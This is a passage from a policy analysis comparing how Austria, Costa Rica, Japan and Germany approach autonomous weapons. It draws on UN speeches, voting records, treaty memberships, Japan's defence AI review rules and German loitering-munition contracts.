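In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, summarised by Automated Decision Research, Costa Rica called it "imperative to launch an open mandate within the framework of the United Nations". That wording allows for either the CCW or the General Assembly, so Costa Rica had not tied itself to a forum with a veto. It wanted meaningful human control "at all stages", presumably including design and training, partly because of bias. Farm workers in rural Central America commonly carry machetes, and software that learned to recognise armed men from pictures taken elsewhere might count them as fighters. That mistake would already be in the training data before an officer reviewed the system in the field.

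Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco (2025), urged governments at the General Assembly on 24 September 2025 to conclude a binding instrument "before 2026". Taken literally, that deadline was fourteen weeks away, so he probably meant the Secretary-General's target of finishing by 2026.

On 23 October, in the First Committee's debate on conventional weapons, Ambassador Maritza Chan-Valverde (2025) repeated the demand, asking for a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons and strict export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. This wording was narrower than on 8 October, when she wanted rules for any system that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. "Fully autonomous" was probably shorthand in a brief speech, but in Japan's pledge the word "fully" excludes most of these weapons.

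In April 2026 Alfredo Pizarro Campos (2026), a Costa Rican diplomat in New York, told the UN Disarmament Commission that no autonomous system should select or attack targets without "effective and verifiable human control". Verifying that control would be difficult. Two identical drones may differ only in a software setting that makes one of them wait for a soldier's approval. An inspector could check the setting in a warehouse, but could not tell whether the crew had switched it off during an earlier attack. Verification would probably require logs that the crew could not alter and an army willing to show them to outsiders, but Pizarro Campos did not discuss who would read them.

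He also asked for principles rather than the treaty earlier speakers had requested, because the Commission only deliberates. In the same speech, he warned that each weapon deployed without a legal framework leaves less room to negotiate one.

### Whether Costa Rica is less active than it was

Costa Rica has not changed its position, but it has become less prominent in Geneva. In 2023 it hosted a conference, co-sponsored a draft treaty and belonged to the core group behind Austria's first resolution. At the expert group's March 2026 session, Austria spoke more often than any state except Russia, according to a count by Automated Decision Research. Colombia, Cuba and Panama each spoke at least five times, but Costa Rica did not.

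Speeches are a crude measure, and the decline is less obvious in New York. Costa Rica was among the first sponsors of the 2025 resolution. Chan-Valverde chaired the First Committee when it approved the 2024 resolution and opened the May 2025 consultations in that role, though as chair she was supposed to be impartial rather than argue Costa Rica's case.

Costa Rica has not publicly explained why it was not among the seven in October 2026. The group may have had enough Latin American members with Brazil, Mexico and Panama. Costa Rica's having become too quiet cannot fully explain its absence, because Belgium and New Zealand were among the seven and are not on the list of frequent speakers either. Costa Rica could also have been among the states that backed the one-year deadline in November.

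A small foreign ministry like Costa Rica's also has to choose where to use its staff. In 2025 Costa Rica and Spain led the talks that set up a UN scientific panel on AI. Costa Rica's diplomats also prepared a November conference in San José on explosive weapons in towns and took on the chair of the UN's commission on women. The government then nominated Rebeca Grynspan for UN Secretary-General, and Russia and the United States can each veto a candidate for that post. Her candidacy would have been a reason not to antagonize either country, and Costa Rica's security ties to Washington would have been another reason not to antagonize the United States, but no public evidence connects the candidacy or those ties to the seven-state proposal. Limited staff seems the most likely explanation, if only because it would also account for the thin record in March.

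### The reasons the two governments give

| Reason | Austria | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law | Weapons that nobody can adequately explain, predict or control would violate it | It already demands human control, but questions remain open |
| Ethics | Letting machines target people can violate human dignity | It "reduces human beings to mere data" |
| Proliferation | An arms race, and weapons reaching armed groups | Smuggling, crime and the conversion of civilian drones |
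| Neutrality | No visible part | No visible part |
| Having no army | Does not apply | No visible part |

Austria and Costa Rica both say that existing law requires human control and that a new law is also needed. An American diplomat might reply that existing law is then enough. The usual answer is that a general duty leaves each army to judge its own conduct, while a treaty can state what control means. Austria has a somewhat stronger case because it wants prohibitions that go beyond international humanitarian law.

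Austria's most ambitious proposal, made in 2024, was to ban autonomous weapons that select and engage persons "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". This could mean that a machine always violates dignity when it selects a person, which would make drones that hunt riflemen illegal, or that only some such machines do, in which case the drones might be acceptable. The ICRC's proposal has no qualifier about dignity. Austria may have included one to bring in governments that would not accept a full ban. Only 12 of the 58 submissions from governments and international bodies in 2024 referred to a prohibition on targeting people.

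Costa Rica's worries about proliferation come from its own region. Chan-Valverde told the First Committee in October 2025 that weapons "do not remain idle in arsenals" but feed organised crime, and that firearms account for more than 70 per cent of homicides in Latin America and the Caribbean. That April, Costa Rica (2025) had also warned that the spread of autonomous capabilities was making conflicts worse. Austria also mentions armed groups, but for Costa Rica the most likely user of a cheap autonomous drone is a drug gang. A rule on how armies behave would do little to stop gangs from using such drones, which is presumably why Costa Rica's diplomats also raise export controls.

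The two countries say surprisingly little about themselves. Addressing Asian governments in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Ambassador Alexander Kmentt (2026) introduced Austria as the host of the OSCE, a European security organisation, which "fully understands the importance of regional cooperation". André Tinoco appealed to Costa Rica's diplomatic history when he told the General Assembly that the country had shown "for decades that our impact in this Organization is not determined by our size". No speaker mentioned Article 12 or the abolition of the army in any of the four Costa Rican speeches between September 2025 and April 2026.

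Austria and Costa Rica draw on other countries' history rather than their own. Austria speaks of an "Oppenheimer moment", and Costa Rica's André Tinoco recalled how atomic bombs reduced Hiroshima and Nagasaki "to ruins in an instant". Japan's diplomats had mentioned neither city when they wrote to the UN about AI and nuclear disarmament five months earlier.

Costa Rica's lack of an army may still influence what its diplomats can say. Chan-Valverde told the First Committee that every dollar spent on weapons, "on all weapons", favours force over dialogue. An Austrian diplomat could not easily make that argument while the Austrian army was buying equipment, and a German diplomat could not make it at all. The statement is weak evidence that the constitution matters, since a government can object to other countries' military budgets for many reasons, but that explanation fits Costa Rica better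 than any of the other three states.

### The objection that they have nothing to lose

Because Costa Rica has no weapons to give up and Austria is not in a military alliance whose members might object, both can take moral credit for a ban while other states accept the military disadvantages. A Ukrainian or Estonian officer might add that renouncing a weapon is easy for a country that does not border Russia.

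Benjamin Tallis of Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and drones, made a related argument at two of Austria's events. At the Oslo meeting he described an AI arms race in which democracies must not let authoritarian governments get ahead, and said that commanders have always delegated bounded tasks (Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025)). Helsing would lose business under a strict treaty, but he could still be right about the race. Austria's ambassador there, Stefan Pehringer, said that democracies harm their own long-term interests by delaying regulation. His point has some force if the weapons become cheap, because rich armies would then lose their lead and face armed groups with the same drones.

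The objection that Costa Rica has no such weapons to give up is correct, and it limits what others can infer from the country's position. Costa Rica's request for a ban shows only that it favors one, whereas the same request from a government that planned to buy autonomous drones would show that it valued the ban more than the drones. But the merits of Costa Rica's arguments about whether a machine should choose which people to kill do not depend on which country makes them.

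Costa Rica's position also has a drawback. Pizarro Campos insisted that any framework preserve developing countries' access to civilian uses of these technologies. The strict export controls that Chan-Valverde wanted could restrict that access, and Costa Rica would be among the countries that had to ask for licences.

Austria has more at stake than Costa Rica because it has an army, drone makers and plans for air defence, but its proposals would restrict all three only lightly. It would regulate, but not ban, a gun that automatically shoots down incoming drones, since the gun attacks objects, works for seconds at a time and has a crew beside it. Austria most wants to ban machines that target people, and its army has little use for such weapons.

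Low military stakes are a poor general explanation of why states support a treaty. Brazil and Belgium are among the seven. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and a large army, was one of the five most frequent speakers in March 2026. It has long called for binding rules, and it signed the 2025 statement in favour of negotiations. Its richer rival, India, can probably build more of these weapons. A government that expects to lose an arms race has good reason to want the weapons banned, so a military stake can lead a state to support a treaty as well as to oppose one.

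Defenders of small states usually reply that these states depend on law more than anyone else. This is true of Costa Rica, which cannot deter an attack by itself. But a treaty protects it only if the countries that make autonomous weapons accept limits on using and selling them. Traffickers will ignore the protocol, and a manufacturer outside it may sell to any buyer. The more Costa Rica relies on law, the more it needs the major producers to join, as Japan also argues they must. Small states therefore have good reason to want a treaty, but not to be content with one that only they sign.

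Small states have also produced treaties before. Austria wrote the first draft of the ban on anti-personnel mines, and a Costa Rican diplomat, Elayne Whyte Gómez, presided over the nuclear ban negotiations. Gerald Folkvord of Amnesty International said at the Oslo meeting that the mine talks made real progress once people from affected regions joined them, and he thanked Austria for taking autonomous weapons out of the CCW's "exclusive club". His example shows that outsiders can get a treaty written, but not how far armed states will obey it. Many armies destroyed their mines, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban.

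Even the mine ban has lost members. In October 2025 Chan-Valverde expressed "deep concern" about states leaving humanitarian disarmament treaties. She named none, but Finland, Poland and the Baltic states were leaving the mine treaty that year because they feared Russia. They had kept the ban while they felt safe and dropped it when they thought they might need mines, much as one would expect if the objection is right. Austria stayed in, but it does not border Russia. It had, however, outlawed mines and cluster munitions at home before other countries agreed to, and a similar law on autonomous weapons would answer the objection better than another resolution.

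## Votes, endorsements and treaty memberships compared

Diplomats can leave a difficult question out of a speech, but in a recorded vote they must choose yes, no or abstain, or stay away. The four states' votes can also be compared with those of other states that share some of their circumstances.

South Korea, Poland and Italy, like Japan, are American allies. South Korea also shares most of Japan's dangerous neighbours, but its constitution renounces only wars of aggression. Italy's postwar constitution, like Japan's, rejects war as a means of settling international disputes, but Italy still became a founding member of NATO. Poland, also in NATO, borders both Russia and Ukraine. Ireland and Switzerland are neutral. New Zealand has a 1951 defence pact with the United States, which suspended its obligations in 1986 because New Zealand would not admit nuclear-armed ships. Panama is the nearest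 match to Costa Rica, since it dissolved its army after the American invasion of 1989 and later changed its constitution to ban having one.

### Four years of votes on autonomous weapons

The General Assembly votes on each disarmament resolution twice. All 193 members can vote in the First Committee in October or November, and again in the full Assembly some weeks later.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
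|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 yes, 5 no, 8 abstentions | 152 yes |
| 2024 | 161 yes, 3 no, 13 abstentions | 166 yes, 3 no, 15 abstentions |
| 2025 | 156 yes, 5 no, 8 abstentions | 164 yes, 6 no, 7 abstentions |
| 2026 | 163 yes, 5 no | – |

These totals partly measure attendance, although Stop Killer Robots treats them as a measure of support in headlines such as *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). In 2023 the resolution lost twelve yes votes between the committee and the full Assembly, though its text had not changed. In 2024 it gained five, from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, as *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024) notes. The rise from 156 to 163 in the committee between 2025 and 2026 is therefore too small to prove that any state changed its position, but it does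 show that Austria could ask for negotiations without losing its majority.

India changed its vote from no in 2023 to an abstention in 2024 and yes in 2025. It was one of five opponents in 2023, along with Belarus and Mali, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Over those years India's diplomats kept arguing in Geneva for more deliberation and for consensus, so they seem to have given up very little by voting yes.

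Co-sponsoring a resolution shows somewhat more commitment than voting for it, because a government puts its name on the text before it knows who else will. Austria's resolution had 43 co-sponsors in 2023 and, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), 27 in 2024. Atlas of Wars reports that Italy co-sponsored the 2023 text, so an American ally could do this without much trouble, at least while the United States supported the resolution.

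### Which allies followed when Washington changed its vote

The United States supported the resolution in 2023 and again in 2024, when only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it. On 6 November 2025 it was one of five states that voted no, along with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations roll call. It voted no again in October 2026.

If allies followed the United States when voting on autonomous weapons, some of them should have changed their votes in 2025, when it stopped voting in favour. Japan, Germany, Italy and South Korea voted yes in both 2024 and 2025. Poland abstained in both years, so it was not following the American vote in 2024.

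Four other NATO members, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, abstained in 2024 and voted yes in 2025. The United States went from yes to no, so loyalty to Washington does not explain their shift. They may have changed their votes because the text changed. The 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York, which some governments saw as a rival to the CCW, while the 2025 resolution mainly asked the CCW's parties to finish their work.

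The governments that moved towards the American position were Israel, which went from abstaining to voting no, and Argentina, which abstained in 2025 but not in 2024. Neither has a defence treaty with the United States like Japan's or Germany's, but both governments were politically close to the Trump administration.

A second pair of votes gives the same result. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor a resolution on military AI in general, first introduced in 2024. The United States voted for it that year and against it in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The text did little more than arrange three days of informal talks in Geneva. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate who introduced it thanked 63 co-sponsors and said the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint". Just Security's *AI in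 the Military Domain* (2026) recounts American diplomats' objection that settling the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty.

The full Assembly adopted the military AI resolution on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. None of the four states or the seven comparison states voted against it or abstained. South Korea, a US ally that hosts about 28,500 American soldiers, had co-written the resolution. The United States then stayed away from the talks in June 2026, where most of the governments present wanted a permanent UN process.

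So allies do not simply copy the American vote, at least on resolutions like these. But the votes are a limited test of American influence, because none of the resolutions is binding and there is no public sign that American diplomats pressed their allies hard to vote no. An ally that departs from the American position on a nonbinding resolution may still follow it in treaty negotiations. Voting no would also have put Japan or Germany in a very small group with Russia and North Korea, which is a reason to avoid it even for a government that agreed with the American objection.

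### What Japan's yes left out

More than 90% of the states that voted on the 2025 resolution in the full Assembly voted yes, so a yes vote does little to distinguish one state from another.

The roll call is a better test, because any delegation can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph. In November 2025 delegations requested separate votes on much of the autonomous weapons text. Two of these paragraphs directly concerned a treaty. One, in the preamble, only noted that the UN Secretary-General had called for a legally binding instrument. The other asked the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations".

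The paragraph on future negotiations passed by 135 votes to 5, with 13 abstentions. Of the 18 states that voted against it or abstained, eight still voted for the resolution as a whole: India, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, Paraguay, Romania and South Korea.

Japan also abstained on the line about the Secretary-General, although that line committed nobody to anything. This abstention is the clearest evidence in the voting record that the Japanese government did not want to move closer to a treaty. It is consistent with what Japanese diplomats had written the year before, that effective rules matter more than binding ones.

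Japan's abstentions on both paragraphs could have been a polite compromise between the United States, which voted no on both, and the majority, but the alliance did not require such caution. Australia, Britain and Canada are also American allies and had sponsored the 2023 draft articles with Japan and the United States, yet they voted yes on both paragraphs. South Korea was the only other sponsor of those articles to abstain on both. Like Japan, it is an American ally and is close to North Korea and China.

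The United States opposed two more paragraphs, one of them alone, but Japan and South Korea voted for both. They seem to have objected only to the two references to a treaty or to negotiations.

Oddly, Poland abstained on the Secretary-General's call and on the resolution as a whole, but voted for the paragraph on future negotiations. It may have objected to the General Assembly dealing with the subject at all, but not to negotiations in the CCW. It may also have voted by mistake, since delegates cast many votes in a week.

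Germany and Italy voted yes every time. In the 2025 roll call on autonomous weapons, Germany voted the same way as Austria and Costa Rica. They differ in things that states don't vote on, such as who drafts the text and who is prepared to say "legally binding" in Geneva.

### REAIM and the American declaration

Governments have also endorsed texts on military AI outside the UN. In 2023 the United States presented a political declaration that sets out good practices for armed forces using AI and autonomy. It invited other governments to join. The REAIM summits in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 each produced a text.

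Endorsements of these texts in the earlier years are a poor test of alliances. The United States endorsed the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024, and neutral states as well as allies endorsed its own declaration. In 2025, Japan and Austria both expressed support for the summits and the declaration, although they disagree about a treaty.

Just Security reports that the United States has suspended work on its own declaration, so its allies still endorse a text that Washington no longer promotes. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Spain, the host, lists the 45 states that endorsed the 2026 REAIM text. The list includes Japan, Germany, Italy, South Korea, Austria, Ireland, Switzerland and Panama, but not the United States, Costa Rica, New Zealand or Poland.

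Most of the allies again signed without the United States. The American absence was milder than its no votes at the UN. According to Just Security, the United States has become less supportive of REAIM but has not rejected it as it rejects a UN role, so Japan and Germany were not defying the United States by signing.

Costa Rica's absence is harder to explain. It may see voluntary texts as a distraction from the treaty it wants, although Panama also wants a treaty and endorsed this text. Costa Rica may instead have sent nobody with authority to sign, or may not have got round to endorsing the text. States can add their names to such lists later. Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

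### Rates of agreement with the United States

The table shows six acts on which each state's position is on record. The last column counts how often the state did exactly what the United States did. The table omits the October 2026 vote because early reports named only a few states. Japan was not among the five states that voted against in October 2026.

| State | Resolution, 2024 | Resolution, 2025 | Secretary-General's treaty call, 2025 | Future negotiations, 2025 | Military AI, 2025 | REAIM text, 2026 | Matches |
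|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | No | No | No | Absent | – |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | Endorsed | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Endorsed | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Austria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Endorsed | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Costa Rica | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Absent | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | Endorsed | 1 of 6 (17%) |
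| Poland | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | Yes | Absent | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Endorsed | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Ireland | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Endorsed | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Endorsed | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| New Zealand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Absent | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Panama | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Endorsed | 1 of 6 (17%) |

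The method wrongly ranks Costa Rica, which has no army, and New Zealand, which turned away nuclear-armed ships, as the closest partners of the United States on military AI. This happens because it counts Costa Rica's absence from a summit text as agreement with the American absence, and Japan's abstention as full disagreement with an American no vote.

A fairer method drops REAIM and gives half a mark when a state abstained and the United States did not. Japan then scores one mark for the 2024 resolution, half a mark for each of the two paragraphs, and nothing for the 2025 resolution or military AI, for a total of two out of five, or 40 per cent. South Korea gets the same score. Poland gets 30 per cent, for three abstentions. Germany, Italy, Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland, Switzerland, New Zealand and Panama each get 20 per cent.

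The second set of figures separates Japan from Germany, but it deserves little weight because three of the five votes concern one resolution and the whole gap comes from two abstentions on a single day. Choosing different paragraphs would change the percentages, but with any choice Japan votes like South Korea and Germany votes like Austria.

That grouping fits poorly with the view that constitutions explain these positions. The country that most closely matches Japan has no equivalent of Article 9. Italy's constitution renounces war, but Italy votes with Germany, Ireland and Panama. Alliances alone don't seem to explain the grouping either, because Italy and Germany depend on American nuclear protection as much as South Korea does.

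The low scores also don't show which country changed its position. In 2024 all of these eleven states except Poland voted with the United States on autonomous weapons. A year later none of them did, because the United States changed its vote while all eleven repeated theirs. Germany's low agreement rate over the whole period therefore mostly reflects a change in the US position rather than German independence.

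### Landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Joining a treaty demands more of a state than a vote does, because the state has to change its laws and sometimes destroy weapons. Since the 1990s, governments have negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017), none of which the United States has joined. Cluster munitions are shells or bombs that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Some of these don't explode at first and can go off later when a farmer or child finds them.

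| State | Mines (1997) | Cluster munitions (2008) | Nuclear weapons (2017) | Same as the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Party | Party | Outside | 1 of 3 |
| Germany | Party | Party | Outside | 1 of 3 |
| Austria | Party | Party | Party | 0 of 3 |
| Costa Rica | Party | Party | Party | 0 of 3 |
| South Korea | Outside | Outside | Outside | 3 of 3 |
| Poland | Left in 2026 | Outside | Outside | 3 of 3 |
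| Italy | Party | Party | Outside | 1 of 3 |
| Ireland | Party | Party | Party | 0 of 3 |
| Switzerland | Party | Party | Outside | 1 of 3 |
| New Zealand | Party | Party | Party | 0 of 3 |
| Panama | Party | Party | Party | 0 of 3 |

The states differ much more in these memberships than in their votes. The memberships also suggest that Japan and Germany break with the United States when a weapon is not central to extended deterrence, and stay aligned with it when the weapon is. Neither country depends on American mines for its safety, but both governments believe they depend on American nuclear weapons. The nuclear ban forbids its parties from helping or encouraging anyone to keep such weapons, and from letting another state station them on their territory. Germany would therefore have to send away the American nuclear bombs stored there in order to join.

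The cluster munitions treaty shows how a ban can accommodate allies' concerns. Its Article 21 lets parties join military operations with states outside the treaty, even if those states might use cluster munitions. A German officer in a joint headquarters can therefore plan an offensive with American colleagues whose artillery has cluster shells. The officer may not fire them, or expressly ask for them where the choice of munition is Germany's alone. Parties must also try to discourage others from using the weapons. Several American allies, including Japan, had wanted such a clause, but campaigners disliked it because it seemed to permit complicity in the weapons' use. Without it, the treaty might have lost some of the medium-sized military powers whose stocks it removed.

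The mine treaty had no such clause, and Japan hesitated over it in 1997, partly because of the American forces on its territory. Obuchi Keizō, the new foreign minister, decided to sign anyway. Who is minister may therefore matter, and none of the simpler explanations accounts for this.

Japan has since become one of the treaty's main defenders. In November 2025 it joined Cambodia and Zambia in sponsoring the yearly resolution supporting the mine ban. The committee passed it by 154 votes to 1, with Russia against, according to the United Nations roll call. The United States, South Korea, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states were among the 23 that abstained.

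Japan and South Korea voted alike on autonomous weapons but disagree about mines. Geography can explain the difference, but extended deterrence cannot, because the American nuclear promise covers both countries. South Korea expects an invasion to come over a land border that both sides have mined, and Poland has begun to think the same way about its eastern border. An attacker would have to reach Japan by sea, and Germany now borders only allies, apart from Switzerland and Austria, which pose little threat. Governments apparently give up weapons they do not expect to need at home, regardless of who their ally is.

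The rule holds up better for nuclear weapons. No NATO member has joined the nuclear ban, and neither has Japan, South Korea or Australia. The Philippines has joined, although it also has a defence treaty with the United States. It does not build its defence policy around American nuclear weapons, so reliance on those weapons seems to matter more than the alliance itself. Switzerland is harder to explain by this rule because it has no allies but has still not joined. One reason is that Swiss officials thought the country might want a nuclear power's protection in an extreme emergency.

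Several votes from 2025 test the rule. On a resolution about the treaty that bans nuclear test explosions, 172 states voted in favor and only the United States voted against. Japan and Germany were among the sponsors. Their sponsorship breaks the rule if "central to extended deterrence" means anything nuclear. But the United States kept its arsenal in service for decades after its last test in 1992, so an ally could support a test ban without thinking that the ban weakened the American promise to defend it.

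A resolution on the ethics of nuclear weapons addressed the weapons more directly. Austria and Costa Rica were among its main sponsors. Germany voted no, along with the United States, Italy, Poland and South Korea. Japan abstained, as it often does on nuclear resolutions, and so did Switzerland. Japan's vote was further from the US position than Germany's, the reverse of their positions on autonomous weapons. The memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is an obvious explanation for Japan's abstention. If so, that memory affects how Japan votes on nuclear weapons but has not carried over to its position on autonomous weapons.

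One resolution covered both AI and nuclear weapons, demanding that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9. Forty-four states abstained, compared with five in the vote on military AI in general. The United States, Britain and France voted no, although they had promised the same thing in 2022. Japan and Germany did not vote no. The higher number of abstentions is consistent with governments becoming more cautious when a text on AI also concerns nuclear weapons.

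By contrast, Japan is willing to oppose the United States on small arms. On 29 October 2026, the day it voted on autonomous weapons, the First Committee also voted 178 to 1 for a resolution from Japan, Colombia and South Africa against the illicit trade in small arms. Only the United States voted against it, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). Governments had adopted the text without a vote in each of the previous four years. Japan did not soften or withdraw the resolution to spare its ally embarrassment.

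By this rule, Japan and Germany should feel free to support a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the American promise to defend them does not depend on such weapons today in the way it depends on nuclear ones. Germany roughly fits, since it voted for every paragraph and has said it wants a prohibition. Japan does not fit, because it would not vote for a sentence that looked forward to negotiations on autonomous weapons, even though it has joined two other weapons bans without the United States and defends one of them every year.

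The difference may be timing. Japan gave up mines and cluster munitions when it already knew what they did and how little it needed them. Autonomous weapons are new, and a government that expects to fight a larger navy with fewer sailors may think it will need many of them. Japan would then be in the position South Korea is in with mines. On this reading, Japan's stance on a weapon depends more on how much it needs the weapon for its own defence than on the weapon's role in the American commitment to defend Japan.

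Of the seven states that proposed a protocol in October 2026, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama belong to the nuclear ban treaty, Brazil has signed it, and Belgium has done neither. The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons seems to draw largely on governments that had already decided a nuclear ban was worth having even if the nuclear-armed states stayed out. Costa Rica made the same decision, while Japan and Germany decided the opposite and may have learned from it to distrust treaties that their ally will not sign.

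A protocol on autonomous weapons could include a clause like Article 21, and Japan and Germany would have good reason to ask for one. The clause would be harder to apply than Article 21, because a cluster shell is clearly used by whoever fires it, while an autonomous attack may rely on another country's data. Suppose that a Japanese radar crew tracks landing craft and passes the data to a network, and that drones from the United States, which has not joined the protocol, use the data to choose which vessel to strike. The crew would probably have broken no rule, because no Japanese officer asked for an autonomous attack and Japan did not have sole control over the choice of weapon. That would make the protocol easier for Japan to join, but it would also let a member's forces supply almost everything an ally needs for an autonomous attack except the drone.

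## Weapons programmes and ties to allied forces

Japan and Germany both plan to field large numbers of attack drones with software that helps find targets. Their purchases provide a check on what their diplomats say, because contracts and service rules must specify what the machine does and what the operator does. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) treats procurement as one way states carry out policy commitments and legal duties. States can also neglect those commitments and duties in procurement, where they face less scrutiny.

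### How Japan reviews an AI weapon

Japan's defence ministry adopted an AI policy in July 2024 and added a procedure for developers in June 2025. The ministry's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) applies mainly to prototypes that use machine learning. A hypothetical case would be a ministry project to develop an uncrewed boat that searches a strait for landing craft and rams them with an explosive charge.

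Officials first ask whether the AI affects anything with destructive capability. A boat whose software picks out landing craft goes to a legal and policy review for that reason. If the software only predicted engine faults, the boat would count as low-risk and the project office could assess it alone.

That review takes place before the project starts and includes legal experts. The reviewers ask whether the Self-Defense Forces could use the boat in line with international humanitarian law and Japanese law, for example whether it can tell a landing craft from a ferry. They also check that it is not a lethal autonomous weapon that operates "completely without human involvement", the wording of Japan's 2024 pledge. The ministry cancels the project if the boat fails on either point, and otherwise classifies the boat as a high-risk system.

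The ministry's own AI specialists then examine the boat several times, including before design approval, testing and operation. They check that operators can intervene at the right moment and that the design discourages them from trusting the software too much. They also check the training data for bias, and look for records that would let someone review the developers' work later and a mechanism that limits the harm from a malfunction.

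The procedure is slightly stricter than the pledge on human involvement, because reviewers must also ask whether the design allows "an appropriate level of human judgment to intervene". But the ministry, like Japan's diplomats, has not defined "appropriate". It describes the requirement as current policy, which it may revise if Japan's views change during international talks.

The low-risk class may also cover more systems than its name suggests. A program that sorts satellite pictures and gives an officer a list of ships has no destructive function of its own. If it runs on a computer separate from any weapon, it could probably avoid the legal review, even though the officer may fire missiles at every ship on the list.

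### Coastal drones from foreign makers

SHIELD, Japan's best-known drone programme, may avoid the review altogether. It is meant to stop an invasion fleet near the coast. In the Ministry of Defense's *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi* (2025), Koizumi said the Self-Defense Forces would first hit the fleet with long-range missiles, then send large numbers of drones against the ships that came close to remote islands. Jiji Press's *Japan Eyes Mass Drone Use for Coastal Defense* (2026) reports that SHIELD will use thousands of drones of more than ten types, some to attack ships and others to gather information or protect radar sites.

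The ministry requested ¥128.7 billion for SHIELD for fiscal 2026, according to The Diplomat (2025). It received ¥100.1 billion, roughly 1 per cent of the defence budget. The ministry wants the system in place during fiscal 2027. Naval News' *Japan requests largest-ever defense budget for fiscal year 2026* reports that, to meet that deadline, officials plan to buy existing drones, mainly from foreign manufacturers they have not named.

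The review procedure covers research and development, so the ministry can buy a finished drone from abroad without putting it through the test for human involvement. Japan's diplomatic pledge has the same gap. The ministry promises not to introduce equipment that the law forbids, and Japan must check any new weapon against international law, but neither requires a person to approve an attack.

No public document shows that SHIELD drones will choose their own targets. A leaflet from Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026) describes using first-person-view drones to attack from behind the front. A pilot normally steers such drones through a camera, so people will presumably fly at least some of them. But the leaflet also gives Japan's shrinking population as a reason to build up uncrewed forces, and a force that is short of people will struggle to find a pilot for each drone. The obvious remedy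 is to have one operator supervise twenty drones and approve the targets they find, which leaves less time for each decision.

Yamaguchi (2026) reports that Japan's defence ministry has requested ¥8.9 trillion for fiscal 2027, including funds for more AI, underwater attack drones and government-owned weapons factories.

### Joint development and Japan's export rules

Japan, Britain and Italy are developing a fighter that they want in service by 2035. The fighter is likely to fly with uncrewed aircraft, and in December 2023 Japan and the United States agreed to research AI for such aircraft. Neither project obviously conflicts with Japan's pledge on fully autonomous lethal weapons, and Japan's defence ministry notes that Britain also opposes such weapons.

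Japan changed its export rules because of the fighter. Under its 2014 principles, Japanese firms could generally export finished equipment only for five purposes: rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. Britain and Italy wanted to sell the fighter abroad to spread its cost, and the business case would have been weaker if Japan could not export it. In March 2024 Japan's cabinet agreed to allow sales of the fighter to other countries if they had an equipment agreement with Japan and were not at war.

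Three months earlier, the cabinet had allowed firms to export weapons made under licence to the country that holds the licence. This let Japan supply Patriot interceptors to the United States, which had sent many of its own to Ukraine. In October 2025, Takaichi's coalition parties promised to abolish the list of five purposes. If Japan begins to export drones, the buyers will decide how much human judgment to use, because the ministry's review covers only development.

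### Germany's attack drones

On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved contracts for loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they dive on a target. The start-ups Helsing and Stark each received about €268 million, according to Defense News (2026), and the established arms maker Rheinmetall received a contract in April.

| Munition | Maker | Approval | First contract | Status in November 2026 |
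|---|---|---|---|---|
| HX-2 | Helsing | 25 February 2026 | About €268 million | Passed live-warhead tests; overall qualification continues |
| Virtus | Stark | 25 February 2026 | About €268 million | Passed live-warhead tests; overall qualification continues |
| FV-014 | Rheinmetall | 15 April 2026 | €300 million | To qualify later; deliveries from the first half of 2027 |

Resilience Media reported that the number of drones is blacked out in the procurement documents the committee received, but DW (2026) reported that the Bundeswehr would get thousands.

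The drones work in much the same way. The FV-014 has a range of up to 100 kilometres, can fly for 70 minutes and carries a four-kilogram warhead, according to Janes. An operator sends the drone towards an area, and its software analyses the sensor data and proposes targets. After the operator approves an attack, the drone locks on and flies into the target. The Bundeswehr's procurement press office gives the same account in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), saying that the drone attacks only after the operator decides.

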